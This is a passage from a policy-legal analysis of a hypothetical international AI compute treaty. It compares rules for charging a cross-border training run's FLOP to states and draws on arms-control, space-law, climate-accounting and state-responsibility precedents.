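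The choice of test matters because newer training methods need little bandwidth. If a link of 5 gigabits per second connected each pair of sites in the example, the total bandwidth between sites would be only 15 gigabits per second. The bandwidth test would treat the three sites as separate clusters, but the test of whether they work together would treat them as one.

Each site in the example probably has well over 16 H100s, so A and B would have to declare their sites in any case. The wider definition could help show that the two declarations concern the same run. Parties must register the location and number of their chips and "associated interconnects", and update the register at least every 90 days. If "associated interconnects" covers links to other data centers, B's entry would show its links to A and N. But a run can finish between updates, and Article V doesn't specify which party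 must declare a cluster that extends across a border.

### Data embassies

A host state's law usually applies to the data centers on its soil. An exception is a data embassy, which is a data center in one country that operates under the law of another. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* credits Estonia with pioneering the idea so that it could keep backups of government data in Luxembourg. Bahrain has had a law on data embassies since 2018.

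Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025. The law firm CMS, in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), describes three types:

- A private hub belongs to a foreign government, which uses it only for its own purposes and under its own law. It requires a treaty with Saudi Arabia, and its staff receive privileges similar to those of diplomats.
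- An extended hub belongs to an operator and follows the law of the foreign state with which the hub is associated.
- A virtual hub belongs to a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, but the law of the customers' home state governs it. That state's courts could issue binding orders about the customers' data, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

Suppose B had such a law and the operator from C ran its data center as an extended hub under C's law. A location rule would still count 3×10^23 FLOP against B. B could argue under Article IV that the operator was no longer within its jurisdiction, but the argument is weak because general treaty law doesn't allow a state to use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Still, the arrangement could leave B's regulators without the power to inspect or stop the job.

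The Saudi draft lets the Council of Ministers end an arrangement on national security grounds. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the law's provisions would continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data. About 300 H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed could complete B's share of the run in 30 days. A compute treaty could close this gap by requiring hosts to keep their powers of inspection and shutdown in every data embassy.

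A data embassy could also make control easier for the foreign state. The business news service EnterpriseAM cited Bloomberg as saying that the Saudi law could let the United States control computing power inside data embassies and keep it from China.

Consultation on the draft law ended in May 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records that it "has not been enacted to date". *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a July 2026 summary by the consultancy DGA Group, does not list it among new Saudi AI measures. The draft was written mainly for data storage and processing, so its effect on a training limit is untested.

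### Two ceilings at once

A treaty can use more than one link. In November 1999, thirty states signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, which limited weapons by both ownership and territory. The original 1990 treaty had set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, such as 20,000 tanks each, which lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

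The adapted treaty gave each state a national ceiling on its own tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters anywhere in the treaty area. States with territory in the area also had a territorial ceiling on the ground weapons within their borders, whether their own or foreign. An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. Both states were responsible for keeping within the territorial ceiling, and the owner needed the host's explicit consent before stationing weapons there.

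Boese notes in *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, an analysis for the Arms Control Association, that twenty states set the two ceilings at the same level. These states could host foreign weapons only if they kept fewer of their own at home than their national ceilings allowed.

If compute quotas followed this model, one account could record FLOP by developer and another by location. The developer account would show 1.1×10^24 FLOP for A. The location accounts would show 6×10^23 for A and 3×10^23 for B. No operation would count twice against the same quota. The difference of 2×10^23 between the developer and location totals would show that part of the run took place outside the parties' territory. If a company from N rented chips in B, that work would appear in B's location account. Only work by a non-party's developer on chips in non-parties would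 appear in neither account.

Some details would not transfer well to compute. The adapted treaty exempted ground weapons in transit from a state's territorial ceiling for up to 21 days. A similar exemption for compute would be a loophole, since about 420 H100s could perform B's entire share in 21 days. NATO refused territorial ceilings for aircraft and helicopters because it considered them too mobile to verify. Chips stay in place, but a developer can move a job to another country faster than an air force can move a squadron. Territorial ceilings would therefore be easier to verify for installed chips than for FLOP.

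The adapted treaty never entered into force, so nobody knows how well the two ceilings would have worked. All thirty states had to ratify it, and some did not. Russia's parliament approved ratification and urged the others to follow, according to a document in the Dutch government's treaty database, but the database still lists no date of entry into force.

A ban could link a run to states by both developer and location without tallying the compute each state used. Each party would forbid its own companies from directing a run above the limit anywhere in the world, and forbid anyone from carrying out part of such a run on its territory. In the example, A would have to enforce both rules and B only the territorial one. C would have no duty unless the treaty also covered operators.

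## Dividing a run between states or counting it whole against each

A treaty that links the example run to A and B still needs a rule for how many FLOP to count against each. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans the run but has no rule for dividing it. Four simple rules are possible, and they give very different results for the same run.

### Four charging rules

Let h be the number of FLOP a run performs in one state, T the run's total FLOP across all locations, and L the limit. A state's charge is the number of FLOP from this run that count toward its limit.

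| Rule | A state's charge |
|---|---|
| Host share | h |
| Developer | T for the developer's home state, 0 for all others |
| Whole run | T for every party that takes part in the run |
| Chosen state | T for the one state that the participating parties choose, 0 for the others |

Here, a state takes part in a run if it hosts chips used in the run or is the developer's home state. If a treaty also counted operators, C would take part too. Only parties to the treaty have limits, so nothing is counted against N, but its 2×10^23 FLOP is still part of T. Without that compute, the run would be legal under every rule.

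Suppose that a state breaches the ban whenever its charge for a single run exceeds 10^24 FLOP. (If the treaty required only reasonable efforts, a charge above the limit would not be enough to prove a breach.) In units of 10^23 FLOP, the results are:

| Rule | A | B | Sum of charges | In breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host share | 6 | 3 | 9 | nobody |
| Developer | 11 | 0 | 11 | A |
| Whole run | 11 | 11 | 22 | A and B |
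| Chosen state, if they choose B | 0 | 11 | 11 | B |

B hosts 27 percent of the run, yet its charge can be anything from nothing to the whole run.

### Why a ban has to count the whole run

Under the host-share rule, a ban is easy to escape. If a developer divides a run equally among n host states, each is charged T/n, so the run is legal up to n × L. Four hosts would be enough for DeepSeek-V3 and twenty for GPT-4, although the ban is supposed to stop both. Every state that joined the treaty and offered data centers would raise the real ceiling by another 10^24 FLOP, so the ban could weaken as the treaty moved toward its aim of global membership.

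A developer could then do openly with countries what Kryś and colleagues fear it could do secretly with cloud providers.

Lowering the limit for each state would not solve the problem. To keep a run split across twenty states below 10^24 FLOP, the limit per state would have to be 5×10^22 FLOP. That would forbid a run the size of INTELLECT-1 in a single country, although such a run is far below the level the treaty is meant to stop.

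The threshold is meant to limit what one model can do, and the sites in A, B and N together produce one model, trained with 1.1×10^24 FLOP. Existing proposals follow the same logic. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that they set a threshold for training compute and regulate AI that exceeds it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes preventing training runs beyond a critical threshold. Neither paper describes the threshold as an allowance for each country.

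A ban therefore has to compare T with L. The developer, whole-run and chosen-state rules all do this and differ only in who is held responsible. Host shares could still be useful afterward, for example to divide the cost of an investigation.

### Why a quota can use shares

Operations count equally against a quota whether they belong to one large run or many small ones. Suppose A and B each have a quota of 10^26 FLOP a year. Under the host-share rule, the example run uses 0.6 percent of A's quota and 0.3 percent of B's. Under the developer rule, it uses 1.1 percent of A's and none of B's.

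Counting the whole run against each state would take 1.1 percent from both. The two accounts would together record 2.2×10^24 FLOP, twice what the chips performed. In general, a run of T FLOP with k participating parties would be recorded as k × T. INTELLECT-1, which used 6×10^22 FLOP and machines in five countries, would be recorded as 3×10^23 FLOP if all five were parties.

Counting a joint run whole against each state would make the quotas much stricter for international projects. If A and B did all their training in joint runs, both quotas would be full after 10^26 FLOP, although the treaty was meant to allow them 2×10^26 between them, which they could use if each trained only at home. The penalty would depend on borders, not on how dangerous the models are, though someone who wants less training overall may not mind.

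Dividing T equally between the participating parties would make the charges add up to T, with A and B each charged 5.5×10^23 FLOP. But B would lose 2.5×10^23 FLOP of quota for work done elsewhere, so dividing T by host shares is better.

The closest published proposal to a compute quota is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which would limit companies' FLOP and let them trade allowances. In its economic model, rational companies use fewer FLOP under the scheme than without it. The paper is about efficiency and access, and it caps companies rather than states. Still, trading works only if each operation uses up one allowance, and counting the whole run against each party would require two allowances per operation when two parties are involved.

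One treaty could contain both kinds of limit, with T determining whether a run is legal and h determining how much of each host's quota the run uses.

### Incentives and information under each rule

The host-share rule requires the least information, because B has to know only how much computation took place on its own territory. B's operator may still have only a rough figure if it knows that 300 H100s worked on the job for 30 days, but not how efficiently. The chips would have performed 2.3×10^23 FLOP at 30 percent of their rated speed and 3.8×10^23 at 50 percent. The developer could give a more exact figure using the model's parameter count and the number of tokens processed at B's site. For 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 3×10^23 FLOP.

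If B has a quota, this rule gives it a reason to meter foreign jobs and charge for the quota they use, but also a reason to understate them. Developers would look for hosts with unused quota. States without an AI industry could earn money by selling theirs, which may help persuade them to join. A large company could then train far more than its home state's quota would allow, as long as enough hosts sold it quota.

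Under the developer rule, B's operator earns the rent but the run counts against A, so B's government has no reason to ask what the customer is training. A has a strong reason to ask, but its inspectors can't enter the sites in B and N without permission. Under a quota, the rule also means that states with large data centers and no developers would never use any of their allowance.

Counting the whole run against each host state would do the most to make hosts careful. State B could breach the ban because of work done in A and N, so it would want a signed statement of the run's total compute and a list of the other sites before letting the job begin. Kryś and colleagues think that detecting a divided run will be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and this rule would give every host government a reason to require that they do.

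The rule also puts the heaviest burden on hosts, since B can't check what a customer tells it about N. It can also be harsh on states that contribute little. A state whose only part in the run was one server with eight H100s, working for a day at 40 percent of its rated speed, would have contributed less than 3×10^20 FLOP, about 0.03 percent of the limit, but its charge would still be 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

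A minimum share would deal with this. If the treaty exempted hosts that contributed less than 10^22 FLOP, a run above 10^24 FLOP would have to be split among more than a hundred host states for all of them to be exempt, and it would still count against the developer's home state. The draft by Scher and colleagues also begins to require approval at 10^22 FLOP. An exempt host should still have to stop its part of the run once it learned that the run was illegal.

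If one state is chosen, a single government collects the total and answers for the run, but the parties may choose whichever state has the weakest regulator or the most unused quota. B might accept the charge in return for payment, even though it could switch off only 27 percent of the computing and might have no power to make A's company disclose the rest. It might also happen that no state volunteers. A treaty using this rule would need a default, such as charging the developer's home state until another state with real control over the run accepts the charge in writing.

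### Launching states in space law

Space law has dealt with shared projects since the 1960s. It combines something like counting a run whole against each state with choosing one state. *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 2008) contains the treaties.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. It requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorize and continually supervise private activities, but doesn't define that phrase. A compute treaty with the same rule would oblige at least one government to supervise each private run, but would need to specify which.

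The Liability Convention of 1972 defines a launching state as one that "launches or procures the launching of a space object", or one from whose territory or facility the launch takes place. A single launch can therefore have several launching states, including a state that only provides the launch site.

By analogy, A and B would both be launching states of the example run, since both provide territory. A might also count as procuring the run, but this is less certain because the definition refers to a state that procures a launch, and the customer here is a private company. C's position is also unclear, because the data center in B belongs to a company and may not count as C's facility. N would fit the definition, but as a non-party it would not be bound by it.

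States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state can claim full compensation from any of them. Suppose a satellite launched by states A and B causes $90 million of damage on the ground. The injured state can demand all of it from B, even if B did nothing wrong, because liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight doesn't depend on fault. B can then claim a contribution from A. The two may agree in advance how to divide the cost, say $60 million for A and $30 million for B, but their agreement doesn't reduce what the injured state can demand from either.

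Under the Convention, two states whose objects collide and injure a third state divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the degree of fault. The Convention has no formula of its own for dividing the cost of a joint launch.

Under the Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, when a space object has several launching states, they jointly decide which one will register it. That state gives the UN the names of the launching states and the object's orbit, general function, and date and place of launch. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object, but the other launching states remain liable.

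This arrangement would suit a compute ban well. A could register the example run, collect the figures and supervise the developer, while B remained answerable for the whole run. Assigning these tasks to A would save paperwork without giving B an excuse to ignore what happens in its data centers.

The Registration Convention has no rule for when states fail to agree. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that, without a prior agreement, the state that provided the territory or facility should contact the other possible launching states, and that each object from a joint launch should go on the registry of the state responsible for operating it. These are only recommendations, and the resolution expressly isn't an authoritative interpretation of the Convention. If the same rules applied to the example, B would have to contact A as soon as B's operator received the job, and A would normally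 register the run.

The liability analogy is weaker for a quota. Several states can each be liable for the full $90 million, but together they pay no more than that, because the injured state recovers its loss only once and the launching states divide the payment among themselves. If a treaty counted the whole run against two states' quotas, both would lose the allowance and neither could recover it from the other. Liability also begins only after damage occurs, while a compute limit is meant to work before a model has harmed anyone.

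A launch also happens at one time and place, so the launching states are known from the start. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, a training run can gain and lose sites for weeks, so a new host state could join partway through. Space law has had a related problem with satellites sold in orbit to states that took no part in the launch. Hermida (2003) notes that critics counted this among the Registration Convention's weaknesses, though he argued that states could solve it by interpreting the convention rather than amending it. A compute treaty could avoid the problem by requiring the registering state to update the entry before a new site joins.

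It would in any case need earlier deadlines than those for space objects, which states register after launch and must report to the UN "as soon as practicable". A few hundred chips can complete B's share in a month, so an entry made after the run started might not arrive until the model was finished.

### Corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement

For quotas, climate law offers a closer precedent. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own climate target. Article 6 allows one party to count emission reductions made in another toward its target, so both could claim the same reductions. The Institute for Global Environmental Strategies quotes the agreement's general instruction to "ensure the avoidance of double counting".

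The method for doing so is called a corresponding adjustment. The detailed rules are in the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), a text from the UN climate conference in Glasgow. For targets measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, the calculation is:

adjusted emissions = actual emissions + reductions transferred − reductions used

Suppose one country emits 100 million tonnes and another emits 80 million. If the first sells the second a reduction of 5 million tonnes, the first reports 105 million tonnes and the second reports 75 million. The total is still 180 million, because every tonne subtracted from one account is added to the other.

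A compute quota could start from host shares and use the same bookkeeping with the signs reversed, since the host would be passing on a use of compute and not a saving:

adjusted charge = FLOP hosted − FLOP passed to another party + FLOP accepted from another party

If A agreed to take over the work that its company did in B, A's charge would rise from 6×10^23 to 9×10^23 and B's would fall from 3×10^23 to zero, leaving the total at 9×10^23. B could then host foreign jobs without using its own quota, and training by A's company in any party state would count against A's quota.

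Both states have to make their entries. Because B gains from the subtraction and A loses from the addition, the likely error is that B subtracts 3×10^23 FLOP and A adds nothing. The accounts would then show 6×10^23 FLOP when 9×10^23 had been used. To prevent this, the treaty could disallow B's subtraction until A had made the matching addition. In the climate system, the main deterrent seems to be publicity, since a draft decision from the UNFCCC (2022) directs the secretariat to publish persistent inconsistencies in a party's reports.

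Article 6 also requires formal authorization. According to Climate and Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024), the host government issues a letter authorizing a project, which triggers its promise not to count the transferred reductions toward its own balance. A UNFCCC text (2024) lists details for the authorization to specify, including its date and duration, the permitted uses, and the circumstances in which it may change. For compute, A's signature would be the important one, because A would be accepting the larger charge. Its authorization could name the run, the host, the dates and the maximum FLOP, and B could refuse to start the job without it.

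The Paris Agreement has another condition worth copying, which is that only parties that maintain a climate target, track their transfers and have submitted their latest emissions inventory may take part. A similar rule would stop A from passing some of its charge to N, which has no quota to use up.

Compute is easier to account for than emissions in one respect. A transferable emissions reduction must be "real, verified, and additional". "Additional" means that it would not have happened anyway, so someone has to estimate what emissions would have been without the project. Counting FLOP requires no such estimate, because the count includes only operations the chips performed.

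But adjustments would be dangerous under a ban. Suppose the treaty used the developer rule and charged A with 1.1×10^24 FLOP. If A transferred 2×10^23 to a party that had nothing to do with the run, its charge would fall to 9×10^23, and the run would seem legal although the model was the same. Transfers must therefore never change the total that the parties compare with the ban's threshold.

The climate rules are also too slow for a compute limit. Additions and subtractions become final only shortly before the review of the report covering the end of the target period. Some parties may also average their transfers over several years, which would turn B's 3×10^23 FLOP into 10^23 a year over three years. Such delays matter less for emissions, because a country that emits too much one year can compensate by emitting less the next. A state that exceeded a compute quota could also train less the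 following year, but the model would already exist.

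## When a training run is legally the act of a state

A treaty could count the whole example run against State A without making the run A's own act. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains separate promises not to conduct runs above 10^24 FLOP and not to permit them. A tribunal applying the first promise would have to decide which runs are the state's own.

General international law has rules for deciding when conduct is legally the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out most fully in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in Resolution 56/83. But international courts rely on many of them, and the International Court of Justice has called the rule on state organs customary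 law, which binds states without a treaty. The articles and the older cases are existing law, but their application to training runs below is inference.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches an obligation it has accepted. Conduct includes failing to act. The International Law Commission notes that states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over actions.

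A breach requires neither damage nor bad intentions, unless the obligation itself specifies them. If A's government trained a harmless model with 1.1×10^24 FLOP, it would still break a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The breach would occur when the run passed the threshold. A tribunal might treat the run as a composite act, meaning a series of acts that are wrongful only when taken together. Under Article 15, the breach would then extend back to the start of the series and include the early weeks of training.

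The law does not treat everything a state's companies do as done by the state, although in theory it could. This is partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A developer's nationality is therefore never enough to attribute its conduct to a state, though it can be enough for a counting rule.

### State bodies and officials

Article 4 makes the conduct of every state organ an act of the state. The organ can be national or local, belong to any branch of government, and do commercial work. The rule would cover a defense ministry or province that trained a model, or a ministry computing center that lent its chips to an open training network. A state can't avoid responsibility by denying official status to a body that acts as its organ in practice.

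Under Article 7, a state also cannot escape responsibility by showing that its officials disobeyed orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and means. By the same reasoning, if A's ministry told a government laboratory to stop at 9×10^23 FLOP and the staff carried on to 1.1×10^24, the run would still be A's act.

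Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. A compute treaty might lead governments to hire companies to inspect data centers. Those inspections would be acts of the state, but training models for the companies' customers would not.

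Under Article 6, an organ that one state lends to another can act for the borrower alone, but only if it exercises the borrower's governmental authority under the borrower's exclusive direction. If A lent a government computing team to B's border police and the team took orders only from B, training a model for border control would be B's act. If A kept giving the orders, the run would remain A's act. The article does not apply to the operator from C in the example run, because the operator is a private company and was never an organ of C.

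### Private developers and the dispute over control

Most large developers are private companies, so Article 8 matters most. It covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the obligation. Courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that everything the contras did was attributable to the United States. Heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on them, were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still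 responsible for its own support for the contras.

The appeals chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this approach in the 1999 Tadić case. It saw no reason to set a high threshold in every situation. For armed forces, it required only "overall control", meaning that a state must do more than pay and equip them and must also help plan and supervise their operations. A claimant would not have to show who controlled each operation.

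The International Law Commission plays down the conflict between the two decisions. Tadić was a criminal trial of an individual, and the chamber was deciding whether the war in Bosnia counted as international, not whether a state was responsible for a breach.

The issue came up again in the Bosnian Genocide case. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes it as the first case in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test and did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. One judge disagreed, arguing in an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007) that overall control is the better test when a state and the group it controls share the aim of committing international crimes.

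A tribunal hearing a dispute about a compute treaty would probably use the effective control test, which the International Court of Justice has applied twice. The dissenting judge's argument for a looser test would be hard to transfer, because exceeding a compute limit is not an international crime. A company is also unlike an army, for which the Tadić chamber designed its test.

The choice of test would change the result for only some developers. In the table, "yes" means the run is an act of the state.

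| Developer and facts | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory that is part of a ministry | yes, under Article 4 | yes, under Article 4 |
| State-funded company; the ministry only pays | no | no |
| State-funded company; officials help plan and supervise its research but leave this run to the company | no | probably yes |
| Private company; a government contract orders a run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP | yes, as instructions | yes, as instructions |
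| Private company; the contract orders a translation model and leaves its size open | no | no, unless officials also help plan and supervise the work |
| Purely private company with a license | no | no |

The national laboratory is the simplest case only if it is a state organ. If a contractor operates it as a separate company, the training run counts as an act of the state only if it qualifies under Article 5 or Article 8.

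State ownership does not by itself make a company's conduct an act of the state, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, including a government. A tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States declined to treat a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company as an act of the state, since nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. If A owned the developer outright, the key evidence would therefore be the record of who approved the run. A vote by the ministry's representatives to approve a run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP would make a strong case for attributing it to A.

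A company under contract may also do more than the government asked. Suppose A's ministry orders a run of 9×10^23 FLOP and the company continues to 1.1×10^24 FLOP to get a better model. The International Law Commission would ask whether the extra training was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions does not usually bear the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. But if the ministry had effective control of the run itself, the state could not use the company's disobedience as a defense.

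A license does not turn a private run into an act of the state, because the regulator permits the training without ordering it. But the regulator is a state organ, so granting the license is an act of the state. If A's regulator knowingly licensed the example run, A would break its promise not to permit such runs, however independent the company was.

### Runs that a state adopts as its own

Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own, but only to the extent that it does so. In the leading example, the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice distinguished the militants' original attack from the occupation that followed. The occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it.

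A state's approval is normally not enough to make a training run its act. The International Law Commission points out that governments often endorse conduct in a general way without accepting responsibility for it. If A's president praised the company for its new model, the run would remain private. If A declared the half-finished run a national project and ordered the company to complete it, the rest of the training would be A's act. The earlier part might be too, because a clear and unqualified adoption can apply retroactively. Buying the finished model would be weaker evidence of adoption, since a government can use a product without accepting its production as its own act.

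A recent American commitment shows that a government can associate itself closely with private AI developers without adopting their conduct. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed the "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump also signed it. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a voluntary path toward self-regulation.

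Görgen complains that self-regulation has thereby become state policy. Even so, leaving companies to regulate themselves is not ordering or controlling any particular run, and the president's signature does not make the companies' training an act of the United States. But if the United States had promised to prevent large runs, the lack of any public authority to receive reports could count against it.

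### How A can break the treaty through a private run

The developer in the example run is a private company, and nothing suggests that A's government instructed or controlled it. A has therefore not conducted the run. A may still have broken its promise not to permit the run, because a state's own inaction is attributable to it.

Suppose the company tells A's regulator that it plans to use 1.1×10^24 FLOP at three sites, and the regulator does nothing. The training is the company's conduct, but the regulator's failure to act is attributable to A because the regulator is an organ of A. If A has a duty not to permit runs above 10^24 FLOP, that failure breaches the duty.

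Courts have before held states responsible for failing to prevent acts that were not legally their own. Iran was responsible for the first phase of the embassy seizure because it had failed to protect the embassy, even though the militants were not then acting for the state. In the Bosnian Genocide case, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie report, Serbia was not liable for committing genocide but had violated the convention by failing to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica.

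The case against A would be harder to prove if the company had concealed the site in N and declared only 9×10^23 FLOP. The result would depend on how much checking A must do under its duty to prevent private runs. Attribution would work the same way, because a claimant would still be challenging the regulator's conduct and would not need to prove that A controlled the company.

### B's position as a host

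B hosts 3×10^23 FLOP of the run, so it might seem to have helped A break the treaty. Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state in a wrongful act, but only if all of these conditions are met:

- The assisted state itself commits a wrongful act.
- The assisting state knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful.
- It gives the help in order to facilitate the act, and the help contributes significantly.
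- The act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it.

On the original facts, B is probably not responsible under this article, because a private operator from C provided the help, and it went to a private company. If A failed to stop its company, A committed a wrongful act, but that act was a failure to regulate. Renting chips to the developer helped A's regulator neglect its work only in a very loose sense. B could still have broken its own duty not to permit the run.

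The answer changes if both governments are involved. Suppose A's defense ministry orders the run and B's technology ministry supplies chips in a state data center. The run is then A's act and breaches the ban. B is bound by the same ban, so the last condition is also met.

B is then responsible only if it knows that its 3×10^23 FLOP belongs to a run that will exceed 10^24 in total. If A told B about the work in A and B but hid the site in N, B would have reason to expect a lawful run of 9×10^23 FLOP and would not be responsible. If B knew all three figures but believed that the treaty ignored work in non-parties, the mistake would probably not excuse it. In its commentary on coercion, where the wording is similar, the International Law Commission explains that ignorance of the law does not matter, unlike ignorance of the facts.

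It is less clear whether B must also want the breach to happen. The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the commentary requires that the assisting state's organ "intended" to facilitate the wrongful conduct. If B's ministry knew that the run was illegal but cared only about the rent, B would be responsible under the text alone. Under the commentary, it could argue that it did not intend to facilitate a breach, although supplying the chips with full knowledge would be good evidence that it did. A compute treaty could avoid this argument by making knowledge sufficient.

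B's contribution was significant, because without it the run would have reached only 8×10^23 FLOP and remained legal. The International Law Commission accepts that when assistance is a necessary element of the wrongful act, the resulting injury can be attributed to both states. But if A had enough spare chips to do B's share at home, the breach would have happened anyway, and B would not have to compensate for all of the injury.

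There is some precedent for objecting to a host state. After American aircraft used British bases to bomb Tripoli in 1986, Libya held the United Kingdom partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defense, which addressed the legality of the American act but not whether lending a base counts as help.

N could supply chips to A's ministry without incurring responsibility under Article 16, because N never accepted the ban. Article 16 also would not apply if N's government ordered the run and B hosted it, because N would commit no wrongful act for B to assist. B would still have its own duties under the treaty.

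Bringing B before a court could be difficult even with good evidence. The International Court of Justice does not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented. To find that B assisted a breach, the court would have to find that A committed one. The other parties could still accuse B of complicity through diplomatic channels.

### Direction of another state and joint runs

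Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another state in a wrongful act. Unlike Article 8, it requires both direction and control, and the International Law Commission describes the necessary control as domination, not oversight or influence. The Commission gives the example of German-occupied Rome in 1944, where the Italian police forced their way into the Basilica of St. Paul and the Holy See held the German authorities responsible.

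A would therefore not be responsible for the acts of B's government merely because B depended on A for loans or technology, or because A had the power to control B but did not use it. If A did dominate B's decision to host an illegal run, A would be responsible for the whole of B's act, not just for its own contribution as under Article 16. B could not plead that it was following orders, because states have no such defense.

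States may also act as equals. Suppose A and B set up a joint government laboratory, which trains the model on their chips and on rented chips in N. The laboratory is an organ of both states, so the run is an act of both. Under Article 47, other states may invoke the responsibility of each separately. A could not argue in its defence that only 6×10^23 FLOP were performed on its territory, because its wrongful act is the whole run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

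Nauru relied on this kind of separate responsibility when it sued Australia over phosphate lands. Australia had administered the island on behalf of itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and argued that Nauru could not sue it alone. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument, without deciding whether Australia would owe all the compensation or only part. Australia later settled for the full amount of the claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

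If a private developer splits a training run between two host states and neither stops it, each government has separately failed to act. The International Law Commission compares this kind of case to several states separately discharging pollutants into one river, where each is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. One state's greater fault does not excuse another. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, although Yugoslavia appears to have laid them. Likewise, one host state could not excuse its failure to stop an illegal job by arguing that the other should have stopped the developer first.

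Under Article 47, an injured state can't recover more than its loss, however many states are responsible. An illegal training run may cause no measurable loss. But a compute ban would protect a common interest of its parties, and Article 48 lets any state in a group that shares such an interest demand that a breach stop. A fourth party with no connection to the run could therefore call on A and B to halt it and give assurances that they would not repeat it.

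### Replacing the general rules by treaty

States can agree on different attribution rules in a treaty. Under Article 55, a special rule takes priority over the general articles to the extent that the two conflict or the parties evidently meant one to exclude the other. The Convention against Torture, for example, specifies which officials must be involved for an act to count as torture, and its description is probably narrower than the general rules on attribution.

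A compute treaty could instead broaden attribution by making each party responsible for any run directed by a company headquartered in its territory, as if the government had conducted the run itself. A would then be in breach as soon as its company passed 10^24 FLOP, even without evidence of state instructions or control. States might hesitate to accept this, because they would be responsible even if a company had deceived a careful regulator.

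A counting rule alone would not have this effect, since it determines only which state's total includes the FLOP. But the treaty could combine a counting rule with a promise of a result, such as "each party shall keep its yearly total below 10^26 FLOP". A would break that promise if its total reached 10^26 FLOP, even if private companies had done all the training. The breach would not make the companies' runs acts of A.

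## What a host state must do about training directed from abroad

When a private company directs a training run, a state usually breaks its promises only by failing to act. The legal standard for how much it should have done is due diligence, a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm or a breach by others. Courts judge the state's efforts rather than whether they succeeded. Preventing a breach is difficult for B because it sees only one rented job of 3×10^23 FLOP, well below the level of the ban.

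International courts developed this standard in disputes over smoke, mines and paper mills, so applying it to a training run is again inference.

### Where the duty comes from

The International Court of Justice traces the duty to prevent harm across borders to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal limited the principle to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

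The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) added the test of whether a state knew how its territory was being used. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 45 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5 because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

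The court refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, but it accepted circumstantial evidence, since a victim can rarely collect proof inside another state. Albania had been guarding the channel closely. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore. Naval experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelayers.

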